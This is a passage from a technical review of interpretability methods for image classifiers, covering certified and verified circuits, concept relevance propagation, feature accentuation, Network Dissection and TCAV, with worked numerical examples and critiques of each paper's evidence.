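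These are the best results for each kind of circuit when the score is relevance:

| Test set | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Share of channels kept, ordinary | Share kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
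| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate on all five. Averaging over many runs explains only part of the improvement. Anani and colleagues built circuits from every channel that appeared in more than half of the runs, and these did better than ordinary circuits but clearly worse than certified ones. But the improvement depends heavily on how channels are scored. When they scored channels by activation, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 20% to 36%, and with ranks only from 24% to 28%.

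The accuracies are hard to interpret because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100%. Setting the other channels to zero removes much of the evidence for competing classes, so this bias is likely, and it would explain how a third of the network can be so much more accurate than the whole. The ImageNet-O scores also suggest this bias. None of the available labels is correct for those images, so the circuits can't have scored 98% by recognising the objects. Subtracting false alarms, as Andrade and Konkle do, would show how much of the improvement is real.

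The results on ImageNet-A also raise a problem for using these circuits as explanations. The full network classifies 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuit 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87%. On those images, the circuit doesn't show how the full network reaches its answers. It may still be useful as a classifier or as a list of channels to examine.

Two smaller choices also raise the reported accuracies. The ImageNet test reuses the images used to extract the circuits, and the circuit size reported for each test set is the one with the highest accuracy on that set. Both choices also apply to ordinary circuits, so they affect the absolute accuracies more than the comparison with them.

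The paper's results on other architectures are less dramatic. On a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On the language model GPT-2 Small, ordinary and certified circuits both solved all three standard tasks perfectly, but the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer connections. The abstract's figure of up to 80% fewer components comes from GPT-2, and its figure of up to 56% higher accuracy is the relative increase from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A.

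### Stable channels can still be the wrong ones

Anani and colleagues looked at which channels certification removes. For "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels where certification abstained responded to hands and wrists. They conclude that abstention removes spurious cues, features that happen to accompany the object.

The method removes misleading cues only if they are unstable, and a cue is more stable the more consistently it appears in the dataset. Suppose that 10 of 50 car photographs show a car on a road, and the asphalt channel enters the circuit only if a subset contains at least five of these. The random subsets will contain four on average, so the channel will enter the circuit on some runs but not others, and the method will abstain. If all 50 cars are on roads, the channel will enter the circuit for nearly every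 subset, and the method will certify it.

A certificate with a radius of 59 would not cover a dataset of cars on grass, because 59 changes to 1,000 photographs of cars on roads leave at least 941 of them unchanged. Extracting the circuit again from images of cars on grass is a better test. When Anani and colleagues extracted circuits separately from ImageNet and from the shifted sets, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones, especially for OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. This supports their view that certification favours more general features, though they observed the greater overlap on those particular test sets and the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

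### Proofs that cover changes to the image

Hadad and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee. They keep the circuit fixed and ask whether its output stays close to the full network's on every version of a given image whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount. There are infinitely many such versions, so sampling can't check them all.

They therefore use a neural network verifier, a program that computes reliable bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs. They connect the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and use the verifier to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. To find a small circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within the tolerance.

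For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof. In the table, "held" is the share of these sampled circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. The parts are filters (whole channels), except for MNIST, where they are individual neurons:

| Dataset | Parts in sampled circuit | Held | Parts in verified circuit | Average time to verify |
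|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits hold by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than half a second each, but most failed on some image very close to one on which they had worked. Other circuits that researchers have tested only on a list of images, including nearly all those for ImageNet networks, may fail in the same way.

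Hadad and colleagues also use the verifier to prove that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every combination of values that the removed parts could take on inputs from a given region. This avoids having to choose a single replacement value for those parts. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation met this standard, compared with 33% to 63% of those found with average values. Neither replacement was better on all four datasets. Such proofs took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

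The step-by-step search gives a stronger result if adding parts to a working circuit can never break it. Then no group of parts can be removed from the final circuit without breaking it, which rules out traps like {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the regions, this condition holds when they require both kinds of guarantee. It fails for the accuracy test on ResNet-101, where Anani and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as circuits grew.

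The main limitation is scale. The networks come from benchmarks for verification software and process small images, and current verifiers can't handle the largest modern models. Anani and colleagues can certify circuits in ResNet-101 because they treat the network as a black box and only count votes. However, their certificate doesn't guarantee that the circuit's output matches the network's.

Even a complete proof that a subnetwork's outputs match the full network's wouldn't identify the mechanism. In the toy XOR network, the subnetworks {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both give the right output for every possible input, whether the analyst sets the other parts to zero or to their values on any other input. Both would therefore pass verification.

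## Tracing an internal feature back to the pixels of one image

Circuit extraction identifies the channels that matter for a class across a set of images, but not which pixels of a particular photograph each channel depended on. An ordinary heatmap shows which pixels mattered, but it adds up the contributions of all channels, so those of a wheel channel and an asphalt channel can partly cancel at the same spot. To separate them, the analyst needs a heatmap for each channel.

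### Splitting a heatmap by channel

A network with three pixels and two channels is enough to show how this works:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3)
score = 2*h1 - h2
```

For the image (1, 2, 1), both channels have an activation of 3, so the score is 6 − 3 = 3. The gradient with respect to pixel 2 is 2 − 1 = 1, because that pixel feeds both channels. The gradients for all three pixels are (2, 1, −1), and multiplying them by the pixel values gives the heatmap (2, 2, −1).

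Pixels 1 and 2 look equally important in this heatmap. Splitting it by channel shows that they are not alike:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Whole heatmap | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Pixel 2 adds 4 to the score through one channel and takes away 2 through the other.

Achtibat and colleagues compute such maps with concept relevance propagation (CRP), which adds one step to layer-wise relevance propagation. The backward pass starts from the class score as usual. When it reaches a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel to zero except for the selected ones, then continues to the pixels. If mⱼ is 1 for a selected channel and 0 for any other, the amount that neuron j passes to its input i is

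Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × mⱼ × Rⱼ

In the example, the method first divides the score's relevance of 3 into 6 for h₁ and −3 for h₂. To get the map for h₁, it then replaces the −3 with 0 and divides the 6 between pixels 1 and 2 in the ratio 1 to 2.

The relevance in a conditional map sums to the channel's contribution to the score, so an analyst can rank the channels for one photograph by their totals. The analyst can also sum the relevance within a single region. For pixel 2 alone, h₁ contributes 4 and h₂ contributes −2. An analyst could draw a box around the bottom edge of the car and rank the channels by their relevance inside it to see whether wheels or asphalt mattered there.

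Selecting several channels in the same layer works like a logical OR, because the map includes relevance that passes through any of them. Selecting channels in different layers works like AND, because relevance has to pass through a selected channel in each layer. Each map takes a single backward pass. In a ResNet, relevance can bypass a layer through the shortcut, so the maps add up to the whole heatmap only if the analyst splits the heatmap at a point that every route passes through, such as the output of a block.

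The result also depends on where the backward pass starts. Starting from h₂ gives (0, 2, 1), which explains why h₂ is active. Starting from the score gives (0, −2, −1), which explains how h₂ affected the score. Here the two maps differ only in sign, but in a deep network they can also differ in shape, because later layers may depend on a channel's activation at one position but not at another.

### Choosing reference images by relevance

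A conditional map shows where in the image a channel's evidence lies but not what the channel detects, so Achtibat and colleagues display it next to reference images. They choose photographs in which the channel has the highest relevance for a class, rather than the usual choice of photographs that activate the channel most. They measure this relevance either as the sum over all positions or as the value at the single strongest position.

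Suppose a channel for round buttons has an activation of 10 on a photograph of a laptop and 8 on one of a remote control. If its weight is −0.3 for "laptop" and 0.5 for "remote control", its relevance for the correct class is −3 in the first photograph and 4 in the second. Ranking the photographs by relevance instead of activation therefore moves the remote control ahead of the laptop.

Ranking photographs by activation or by relevance gives the same order when the channel is in the last layer, the analyst explains every photograph for the same class, and the channel's weight for that class is positive. Relevance is then the activation multiplied by that fixed weight. The choice of ranking matters when the analyst explains the photographs for different classes, or when there are more nonlinear layers between the channel and the score.

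Achtibat and colleagues also mask each reference image with its own conditional map, hiding everything outside the relevant part. This could help with the clocks that strongly activate the curve detector 3b:379, since a viewer who saw only a clock's rim would probably think of a curve. If the map is inaccurate, however, the mask can hide the wrong parts of the image.

A channel's relevance measures only its effect on the chosen class. The channel may also respond strongly to something that has no effect on that class, and images of it will never appear among the most relevant ones. Looking at the most relevant images therefore doesn't replace looking at examples from all activation levels.

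### Chaining channels into a graph

The same backward pass can show which earlier channels a later one depended on. Suppose a wheel channel has a relevance of 6 for "car", and its activation of 3 consists of 2 from a channel for circles and 1 from a channel for dark patches. The circle channel then receives 4 of the 6 and the dark-patch channel receives 2. Repeating this step divides the circle channel's 4 among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. In a convolutional layer, the method sums these amounts over all positions to get one number for each pair of channels.

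The result is an attribution graph, with channels as nodes and amounts of relevance as connections. Unlike a circuit drawn from weights, it describes a single photograph, so a large weight from a channel that is inactive in that photograph adds nothing to the graph.

An analyst can also draw a heatmap for a path through the graph. If the circle channel raised the "car" score through both wheels and headlights, its conditional heatmap would include both. Selecting the circle and wheel channels together limits the heatmap to circles that raised the score as parts of wheels.

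Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. They began with channel 102 in a late layer, which they describe as "animal on branch", and followed the two strongest inputs at each step. The earlier channels responded to horizontal pieces of wood, brown knobbly textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. This makes the name plausible, as the channel seems to combine a branch with something feathered. But the graph would look much the same if either were enough to activate the channel, so an analyst would have to cover the branch and the bird separately to find out whether both are needed.

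### Birds, watermarks and buttons

Ordinary heatmaps for birds tend to highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so an analyst learns little from them about how the network tells species apart. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the black eye and a red stripe on the head. When they split this heatmap by channel, the relevant channels included one for red spots, one for black eyes and two for dots. The heatmaps for the two dot channels covered the bird's body, and the dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction.

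They also divided the photograph into small regions and labelled each with the channels most relevant there. The red-spot channel ranked second in part of the tail, where the bird also has a red stripe. An analyst could easily have missed this in the ordinary heatmap.

In the second case, the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle that contained a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the channels by their relevance inside this band and looked at reference images for the top ones. Images chosen by activation suggested that these channels detect white strokes, while images chosen by relevance showed that the network used them mainly for writing. The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and found that the watermark helped the prediction but was not decisive, so the network also relied on other evidence.

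They then searched for the other classes to which one of these channels, number 361, was most relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, and the network used the channel to recognise those classes too. It also used the channel for the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Deleting the channel would therefore remove a misleading cue from some classes and legitimate evidence from others, which the heatmap of the safe could not have shown.

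The third case involved four channels in a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. Because they are active in similar places, an analyst might take them for copies of one another. The conditional maps showed that the network uses them differently:

| Channel | Responds to | For "remote control" | For "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
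| 446 | both round and angular buttons | none | none or weakly negative |

Channel 446 is highly relevant for typewriter keyboards instead. The sign matters here because an activation map highlights the buttons for all four channels and can't show which channels count against the class.

### Detecting reliance on a black border

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people find out what a classifier relies on. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image as a cue. People recruited online saw explanations for images with the border and had to say whether it had affected the prediction. Each participant saw one of five methods, with 25 people per method:

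| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The other two methods were ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, and people were significantly more accurate with CRP than with either. Random guessing would give 50% in both columns, so people learned almost nothing from integrated gradients. Yet they were about as confident with integrated gradients (77%) as with CRP (76%), and they rated the CRP explanations the least clear.

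The improvement is large, but it could come from the conditional maps, the reference images or both, because the study changed them together. The participants also knew which artifact to look for, whereas an analyst examining a new classifier usually doesn't and might overlook a border channel among hundreds of others.

### Drawing what drove one curve detector

Going back a single layer may be enough to explain why one channel fired on one image. The OpenAI group that studied the curve detector 3b:379 did this by multiplying each activation in module 3a by its weight to that channel. If we treat the bottleneck between the two modules as linear, these products add up to the channel's value before the ReLU, apart from the bias.

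The products form a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret directly, so the researchers turned them into a picture. They took the absolute value of each product and optimised an image to activate the 3a channels in those proportions at the corresponding positions. Only channels with large products leave a visible mark. Because the values are absolute, the picture includes features that inhibited the detector as well as those that excited it.

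These pictures revealed the faint curves that the researcher had overlooked when labelling images by hand. He had found subtle cases hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages, and he couldn't always tell a real curve from an illusion.

This supports the claim that the detector had found curves the labeller missed, but the method is biased towards that conclusion. Many of the strongest inputs to 3b:379 are detectors for short curves, and optimising an image to activate them will produce curves even if they had responded to something else in the photograph. For any particular image, erasing the faint curve from the photograph and measuring the detector again would show whether it had responded to that curve.

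### Exaggerating a feature in the photograph

Feature visualisation starts from noise and produces much the same picture of a channel for every photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from the photograph itself. If x₀ is the original, f the activation of the chosen channel or class, and g the activations in an early layer, the method looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ × ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

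The second term keeps the new image close to the original, with the distance measured in an early layer of the network. If λ is too small, new patterns appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. Measuring the distance in pixels produced faint patterns across the whole image, while measuring it in a late layer produced distortions. At each step, the method applies the same 16 random crops with added noise to both images.

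The result can help explain mistakes. In one example, InceptionV1 classified a barber's shop as a truck, and exaggerating the "truck" evidence turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In another, it mistook orange-tipped arrows for a chainsaw. A heatmap could have marked the curtain and the arrows, but it would not have shown what the network mistook them for.

The method can also add evidence that the original image did not contain. When the researchers optimised a photograph of an iguana for the classes it inhibited most, such as "school bus", the optimisation still drew a school bus onto the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would hardly change. The amount of change is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the original contained.

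To deal with this, the researchers use a heatmap as a mask, so that changes show only where the original image activated the feature. Heatmaps are usually scaled from their own lowest to their own highest value, but that would make even tiny attributions on the iguana look strong. The researchers instead scale the heatmap by values from many photographs, so the mask can hide everything when all the attributions are tiny.

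Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary visualisations activate the middle of the network very differently from photographs. *Feature Accentuation* repeated their comparison and found that accentuated images followed the typical activations for a class even more closely than real photographs of that class did. This removes one objection to visualisations, but part of the result is expected, because the second term of the formula keeps the early activations close to those of a real photograph. The researchers also noted that the images scoring best on this measure did not necessarily stay close to the activations of the photograph they were meant to explain.

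In one experiment, participants picked which of two photographs strongly activated a feature, after seeing an explanation for a similar photograph. The researchers chose photographs unlike those that activate the feature most. Participants were correct 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the usual strongly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The researchers report a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between the two kinds of explanation. The stronger finding is that neither kind helped people much with unusual photographs.

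### Keeping only the pixels that preserve the prediction

All the methods so far begin with a channel or class and ask what affected it. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, begin by removing as much of the image as possible. For each photograph, they train a small network to produce a mask that either keeps a pixel or blacks it out. The training balances several goals:

- The masked image should produce similar activations in several layers, the same class and similar probabilities.
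- The mask should be small, have sharp edges and form connected regions.
- The class should stay the same when random noise replaces the blacked-out pixels.

The next step is to run the masked image through the classifier and draw a graph of the most active channels. The strength of a connection from channel s to channel d is the sum of the absolute weights between them, multiplied by the overall activation of s. For the final connection, from a channel to the class, it is the absolute class weight times the channel's activation. Another version is based on gradients.

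When a ResNet-18 classified a photograph of an Entlebucher mountain dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the probability of the correct class rose from 0.26 to 0.53. For an otter, about 2% of the pixels were enough. Some masks exposed questionable evidence. One included a dog's leash as well as the dog. Another, for a toilet seat that a network had classified as a paintbrush, kept mainly the decoration printed on the seat.

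These masks show that a small region is sufficient, but not that the network relied only on that region in the full photograph. The rise from 0.26 to 0.53 also means the classifier processed the masked image differently, even though training encouraged it to give the same probabilities. A circuit drawn from the masked image may therefore leave out channels that lowered the score in the original.

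Taking absolute values also hides whether a connection raises or lowers the score. In the three-pixel network, the connection from h₁ to the score would have a strength of 2 × 3 = 6, and the one from h₂ a strength of 1 × 3 = 3. The graph would show h₂ as the second part of the circuit behind the prediction, even though h₂ lowers the prediction's score.

The size of the mask also depends on settings that Suhail and colleagues chose separately for each image. In their examples on ImageNet networks, the weight of the penalty on mask size ranges from 5.3 to 80, and changing the weights can turn a small patch into an outline of the whole dog. Their evidence is mostly single examples, so it isn't clear how often the masks would cover the right region with fixed settings.

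### Networks built to add up exactly

Conditional relevance explains classifiers that were not designed to be explained. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the classifier so that the contributions of its internal features, which the paper calls concepts, add up exactly to each class score.

The design has two parts. The first is a type of layer called B-cos, which has no biases and replaces the usual weighted sum followed by a ReLU. It scales its weights w to length 1 and computes

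output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine similarity between the input and the weights. The second factor shrinks the output unless the two point in nearly the same direction, which encourages the network to learn weights that resemble its inputs. With B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (4, 3), the weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. For this input, the layer acts like a linear one with weights of 0.576 and 0.768, so each input contributes exactly half of the output, or 2.304.

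The second part is a sparse autoencoder without encoder biases, placed between two layers. It represents each position with at most 8, 16 or 32 concepts from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so anything the autoencoder leaves out can't affect the prediction. This avoids the usual problem that circuits between autoencoder features describe only an approximation of the network, but using the reconstruction lowers ImageNet accuracy by up to 3 percentage points.

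Every class score is then a sum of concept contributions, and every concept's activation is a sum of pixel contributions. For a school bus, a concept for yellow accounted for 4.3% of the score. When the network misclassified a photograph of basketball players as volleyball, the concepts for limbs, balls, jerseys and people in shirts contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, which a heatmap of the players could not have shown.

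Contributions also add up exactly in a ReLU network without biases, as the three-pixel example shows. An exact sum alone doesn't make an explanation useful, and it doesn't predict what happens when a concept is missing. In the B-cos example, removing the second input leaves x = (4, 0), which gives a weighted sum of 2.4, a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 1.44. The output falls by 3.168, more than the 2.304 that the second input contributed, because removing that input also changes the effective weight of the first.

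Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested their contributions by deleting concepts. When they deleted concepts from the largest contribution to the smallest, the class score and overall accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by gradients or by another standard measure. At one early layer, accuracy collapsed after they deleted only a few concepts. These belonged to a small set that contributes to every decision. Such concepts may substitute for the missing biases, and they don't explain why the network chose one class over another. Ranking by contribution still worked best when the researchers kept these concepts and deleted only others.

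They also asked 38 volunteers to rate interpretability on a 5-point scale for 200 randomly chosen concepts and 60 randomly chosen channels from a B-cos network without the autoencoder. The volunteers rated the concepts much higher. Random sampling makes this comparison fairer than most comparisons between dictionary directions and channels. Adding pixel maps to the example images raised the ratings of early concepts by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for one that detects upward-facing curves. However, the detailed comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or lower without maps, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement even without maps. The ratings also measure whether people feel they understand a concept, not whether they can predict when it will be active.

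The main practical limitation is that these explanations apply only to the redesigned network, so they can't be used to explain why an existing InceptionV1 recognised a car.

### Checking a channel's map by covering pixels

The most direct way to check a conditional map is to cover some pixels and run the network again. In the three-pixel example, setting pixel 2 to 0 lowers both channels from 3 to 1. The drop in h₁ lowers the score by 4 and the drop in h₂ raises it by 2, matching the two maps, so the score falls by 2 overall. Setting pixel 1 to 0 also lowers the score by 2, but only through h₁. Because the class score falls by the same amount for both pixels, the check has to include the channel's activation.

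CRP inherits the weaknesses of the rule it uses to divide relevance. Suppose a channel computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) and the two input pixels are 1 and 2, giving an activation of 1. Covering either pixel switches the channel off, but the basic rule gives the pixels relevances of 1 and 2 and the bias −2, which suggests that the second pixel matters twice as much. The failure is more visible when contributions nearly cancel, because channels that together hardly change the score then get huge positive and negative maps. If the map changes a lot under a different propagation rule, only the parts confirmed by covering the pixels deserve trust.

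A channel that responds to several things produces a mixed map. In a photograph of a cat sitting on a car, the map for channel 4e:55 could highlight both the cat's face and the front of the car. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel stands for one concept, although they acknowledge that sets of channels often encode a concept together. A channel may respond to several things if its map has separate bright regions, or if its reference images have little in common from one class to the next. The analyst can cover each region in turn to see whether the other is enough to keep the channel active. A wheel detector would give the same result in a photograph with two wheels, so the analyst also has to look at what the regions contain.

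Their channel 361 shows how hard this judgment can be. Letters, whiskers and spider webs are unrelated objects, but all consist of thin pale lines, which is roughly what the images chosen by activation had suggested. The channel may therefore have a single simple meaning that the network uses for several purposes. If a channel is mixed, the analyst can instead compute the conditional map for a dictionary direction or for one of the virtual channels described earlier.

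Enlarging a deep channel's activation grid to cover the photograph and drawing a box around the strongest part creates a different problem, because pixels outside the box can also affect the channel. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, using networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples and show users such boxes as explanations.

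The researchers drew a box around the top 10% of a part's activation map. They then changed only the pixels outside it, using gradients to find small changes that would lower the activation inside as much as possible. In one example, the activation fell by 75%. In another, changing the background moved the box to a different place. The part's activation therefore also depended on pixels outside the box.

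This test is demanding because it searches for the most harmful change, so it shows what could affect the channel, not what did in the original photograph. Covering pixels with plain grey comes closer to answering the analyst's question. Suppose a channel's activation is 10, and it falls to 7 when the analyst covers the box but to 3 when they cover everything else. Most of the evidence then lies outside the box. Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to avoid the problem by showing them each image twice, the second time with everything outside the most strongly activated region hidden, and penalising differences between the two activation maps.

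Conditional relevance goes all the way back to the pixels, so it does not require stretching a coarse grid over the image. But an analyst who looks only at the brightest part of the map can still miss surroundings that helped activate the channel, so both halves of the covering test apply here too.

The material used to cover the pixels can distort the result. A grey square adds edges to the image, which may activate an edge or curve detector or inhibit a texture detector. Repeating the test with a blurred patch and with a piece of another photograph shows whether the result depends on the material. Covering a random region of the same size gives a baseline, since a channel may lose some activation whichever region is covered.

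## Giving internal features human names

By this stage an analyst may know which channels raised the "car" score and which pixels each channel depended on, and will want to call one channel "wheel" and another "asphalt". Calling a channel "wheel" is a prediction that it will respond to wheels in photographs nobody has checked yet, and to little else. Some naming methods start from a channel and search for a word that fits it, while others start from a word and search the layer for a matching direction.

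### Network Dissection

The standard method of the first kind compares a channel's activations with regions that people have labelled. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, combined several labelled datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each channel, the method works as follows:

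1. Run every image through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting all positions.
2. Enlarge each activation grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, add up the marked pixels, the labelled pixels and their overlap across the images, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap divided by the number of pixels in either region.
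4. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a channel marks 200 pixels, the label "car" covers 300 pixels, and 20 pixels are in both. Together the two regions cover 200 + 300 − 20 = 480 pixels, so the IoU is 20/480 ≈ 0.042. The channel passes and gets the name "car", although 90% of the pixels it marks are not on a car and it misses 93% of the car pixels.

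Such a low threshold has some justification. If cars cover 1% of all pixels, a channel that marked pixels at random would have 1% of them on cars, so 10% is ten times the chance level. Zhou and colleagues found that other thresholds changed how many channels got names but not how the networks ranked. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't make "car" a good description of this channel. The best matches are much closer, and some detectors for buses and aeroplanes exceed 0.25.

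The activation threshold in step 1 also affects which name a channel gets. Suppose brown covers 15% of all pixels. If a channel marks only 0.5% of pixels, its IoU with brown is at most 0.5/15 ≈ 0.03, even if every marked pixel is brown, so it can never get that name. If it marked 4% of pixels, the limit would be 4/15 ≈ 0.27. Zhou and colleagues describe two channels that the method named "painting" and "horse". With a looser threshold, the best match for both was brown. They prefer the strict threshold because it brings out what distinguishes the two channels, but the later layers also receive the weaker activations, which "brown" describes better.

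Network Dissection tested its names by showing people the image patches that most activated each channel of AlexNet and asking whether a phrase described most of them. Its names got 37% positive votes in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, while descriptions written by people got 82% and 91%. These figures cover only channels that people had already judged interpretable. Some disagreements were about what kind of thing a channel detects. For example, people described one channel as detecting windows, while the method called it "chequered".

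### Mixing the channels

Network Dissection also made it possible to test whether single channels are easier to name than other directions in a layer. If nameable directions are just as common elsewhere, and researchers simply happen to look at channels, then replacing the channels with random combinations of them should produce about as many nameable units.

A rotation does this without losing any information. With two channels a and b, one possible rotation is

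r₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b
r₂ = −0.8a + 0.6b

If a, which responds to wheels, has an activation of 5 and b, which responds to fur, has an activation of 0, the new values are 3 and −4. The next layer can recover the old values exactly, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × (−4) = 5 and 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0. But each new channel responds to both wheels and fur.

Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer was about as useful for classification. When they retrained the layers above it, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% with the same retraining but no rotation.

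The result is good evidence that channels are special directions, plausibly because ReLU acts on each channel separately, which encourages features to line up with channels during training. The result also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how nameable a network's parts are. When the researchers trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the network had far fewer nameable channels.

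However, a random mixture of 256 channels is a weak baseline. The experiment didn't compare channels with carefully chosen directions, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, so channels can be much better than random directions and still not be the best units. One of the rotated directions also shows that judging by eye can mislead. The patches that activated it most strongly were consistently of heads, but over the whole dataset it matched the concept "head" less well than the best single channel did.

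### Starting from a concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, works in the opposite direction. To find out whether asphalt matters for cars, an analyst collects photographs of asphalt and a set of random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart by their activations in one layer. The direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. For each photograph of a car, the analyst then computes how fast the "car" score changes as the activations move along v:

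sensitivity = v · (gradient of the score with respect to the layer)

The TCAV score is the share of car photographs for which this sensitivity is positive. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and gradients of (2, 1), (1, −2) and (0, 1) for three photographs, the sensitivities are 2, −1 and 0.8, so the score is 2/3. The analyst repeats the procedure with other random photographs and checks that the score differs from the scores for directions representing meaningless "concepts".

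Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures with the class name printed on them. They made some captions wrong to control how much a network could rely on the text, then measured its actual reliance by testing it on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched this measurement.

The score counts only signs, so a concept that raises the "car" score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets the maximum of 1. The direction also depends on the examples. If all the asphalt photographs are grey and the random ones are not, v may represent grey. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* objects more generally that such a test covers only the concepts an analyst thought of beforehand and leaves the rest of the network unexamined.

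### Names from models trained on text

Labelling pixels by hand takes a lot of work, so newer methods get their concepts from models trained on images and text. CLIP-Dissect needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), CLIP computes how well each word matches each image, and the method gives a channel the word whose matches are most similar to the channel's activations across the images. For example, if a channel responds strongly to the first two of four images and "wheel" matches the same two best, "wheel" is a good candidate for the channel's name.

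Oikarinen and Weng tested their method, CLIP-Dissect, on the network's final outputs, where the correct name is known because each output stands for a class. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on a ResNet-50 in *MICLIP*. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect named 95.6% of the outputs correctly, compared with 99.4% for a simple baseline based on activation values and 100% for the method proposed in *MICLIP*. This test is easy because training had already matched each output to a class name and the list contained only those names, whereas a channel in a middle layer may not match any name on the list.

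MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) generates a phrase for each channel instead of choosing one from a list. It uses a small text-generating network trained on human descriptions of channels, and its results were checked against further human descriptions. SemanticLens chooses from a list. It takes the images that activate a channel most, crops each to the relevant part using conditional relevance, and averages the CLIP embeddings of the crops. It then labels the channel with the text from the list whose embedding is closest to that average. In a ResNet-50, this identified over a hundred channels related to dogs.

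All of these methods except TCAV depend on which images they consider. MILAN and SemanticLens name a channel using only the images that activate it most, and those images are a poor guide to what the channel responds to at weaker activations.

### Curves, cups and tilted circles

The name given to a feature can depend heavily on how it is tested. In tests with drawn curves, channel 4a:406 of InceptionV1 appears to detect upward-facing curves, though it oddly also responds at two other angles. In photographs of cups and pans, it appears to detect tilted circles.

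If "tilted circle" is the right name, the two additional angles look less like errors. A circle seen at an angle is an ellipse, whose outline contains curves of several orientations, so a single curve may activate the channel by matching different parts of that outline. But "cup rim" would fit the photographs just as well. A coin lying on a table could help decide between these two names, because the channel should respond strongly to it only if it detects tilted circles. Closing a drawn curve to form an ellipse could test whether the channel instead detects upward curves, in which case it shouldn't respond much more strongly to the ellipse.

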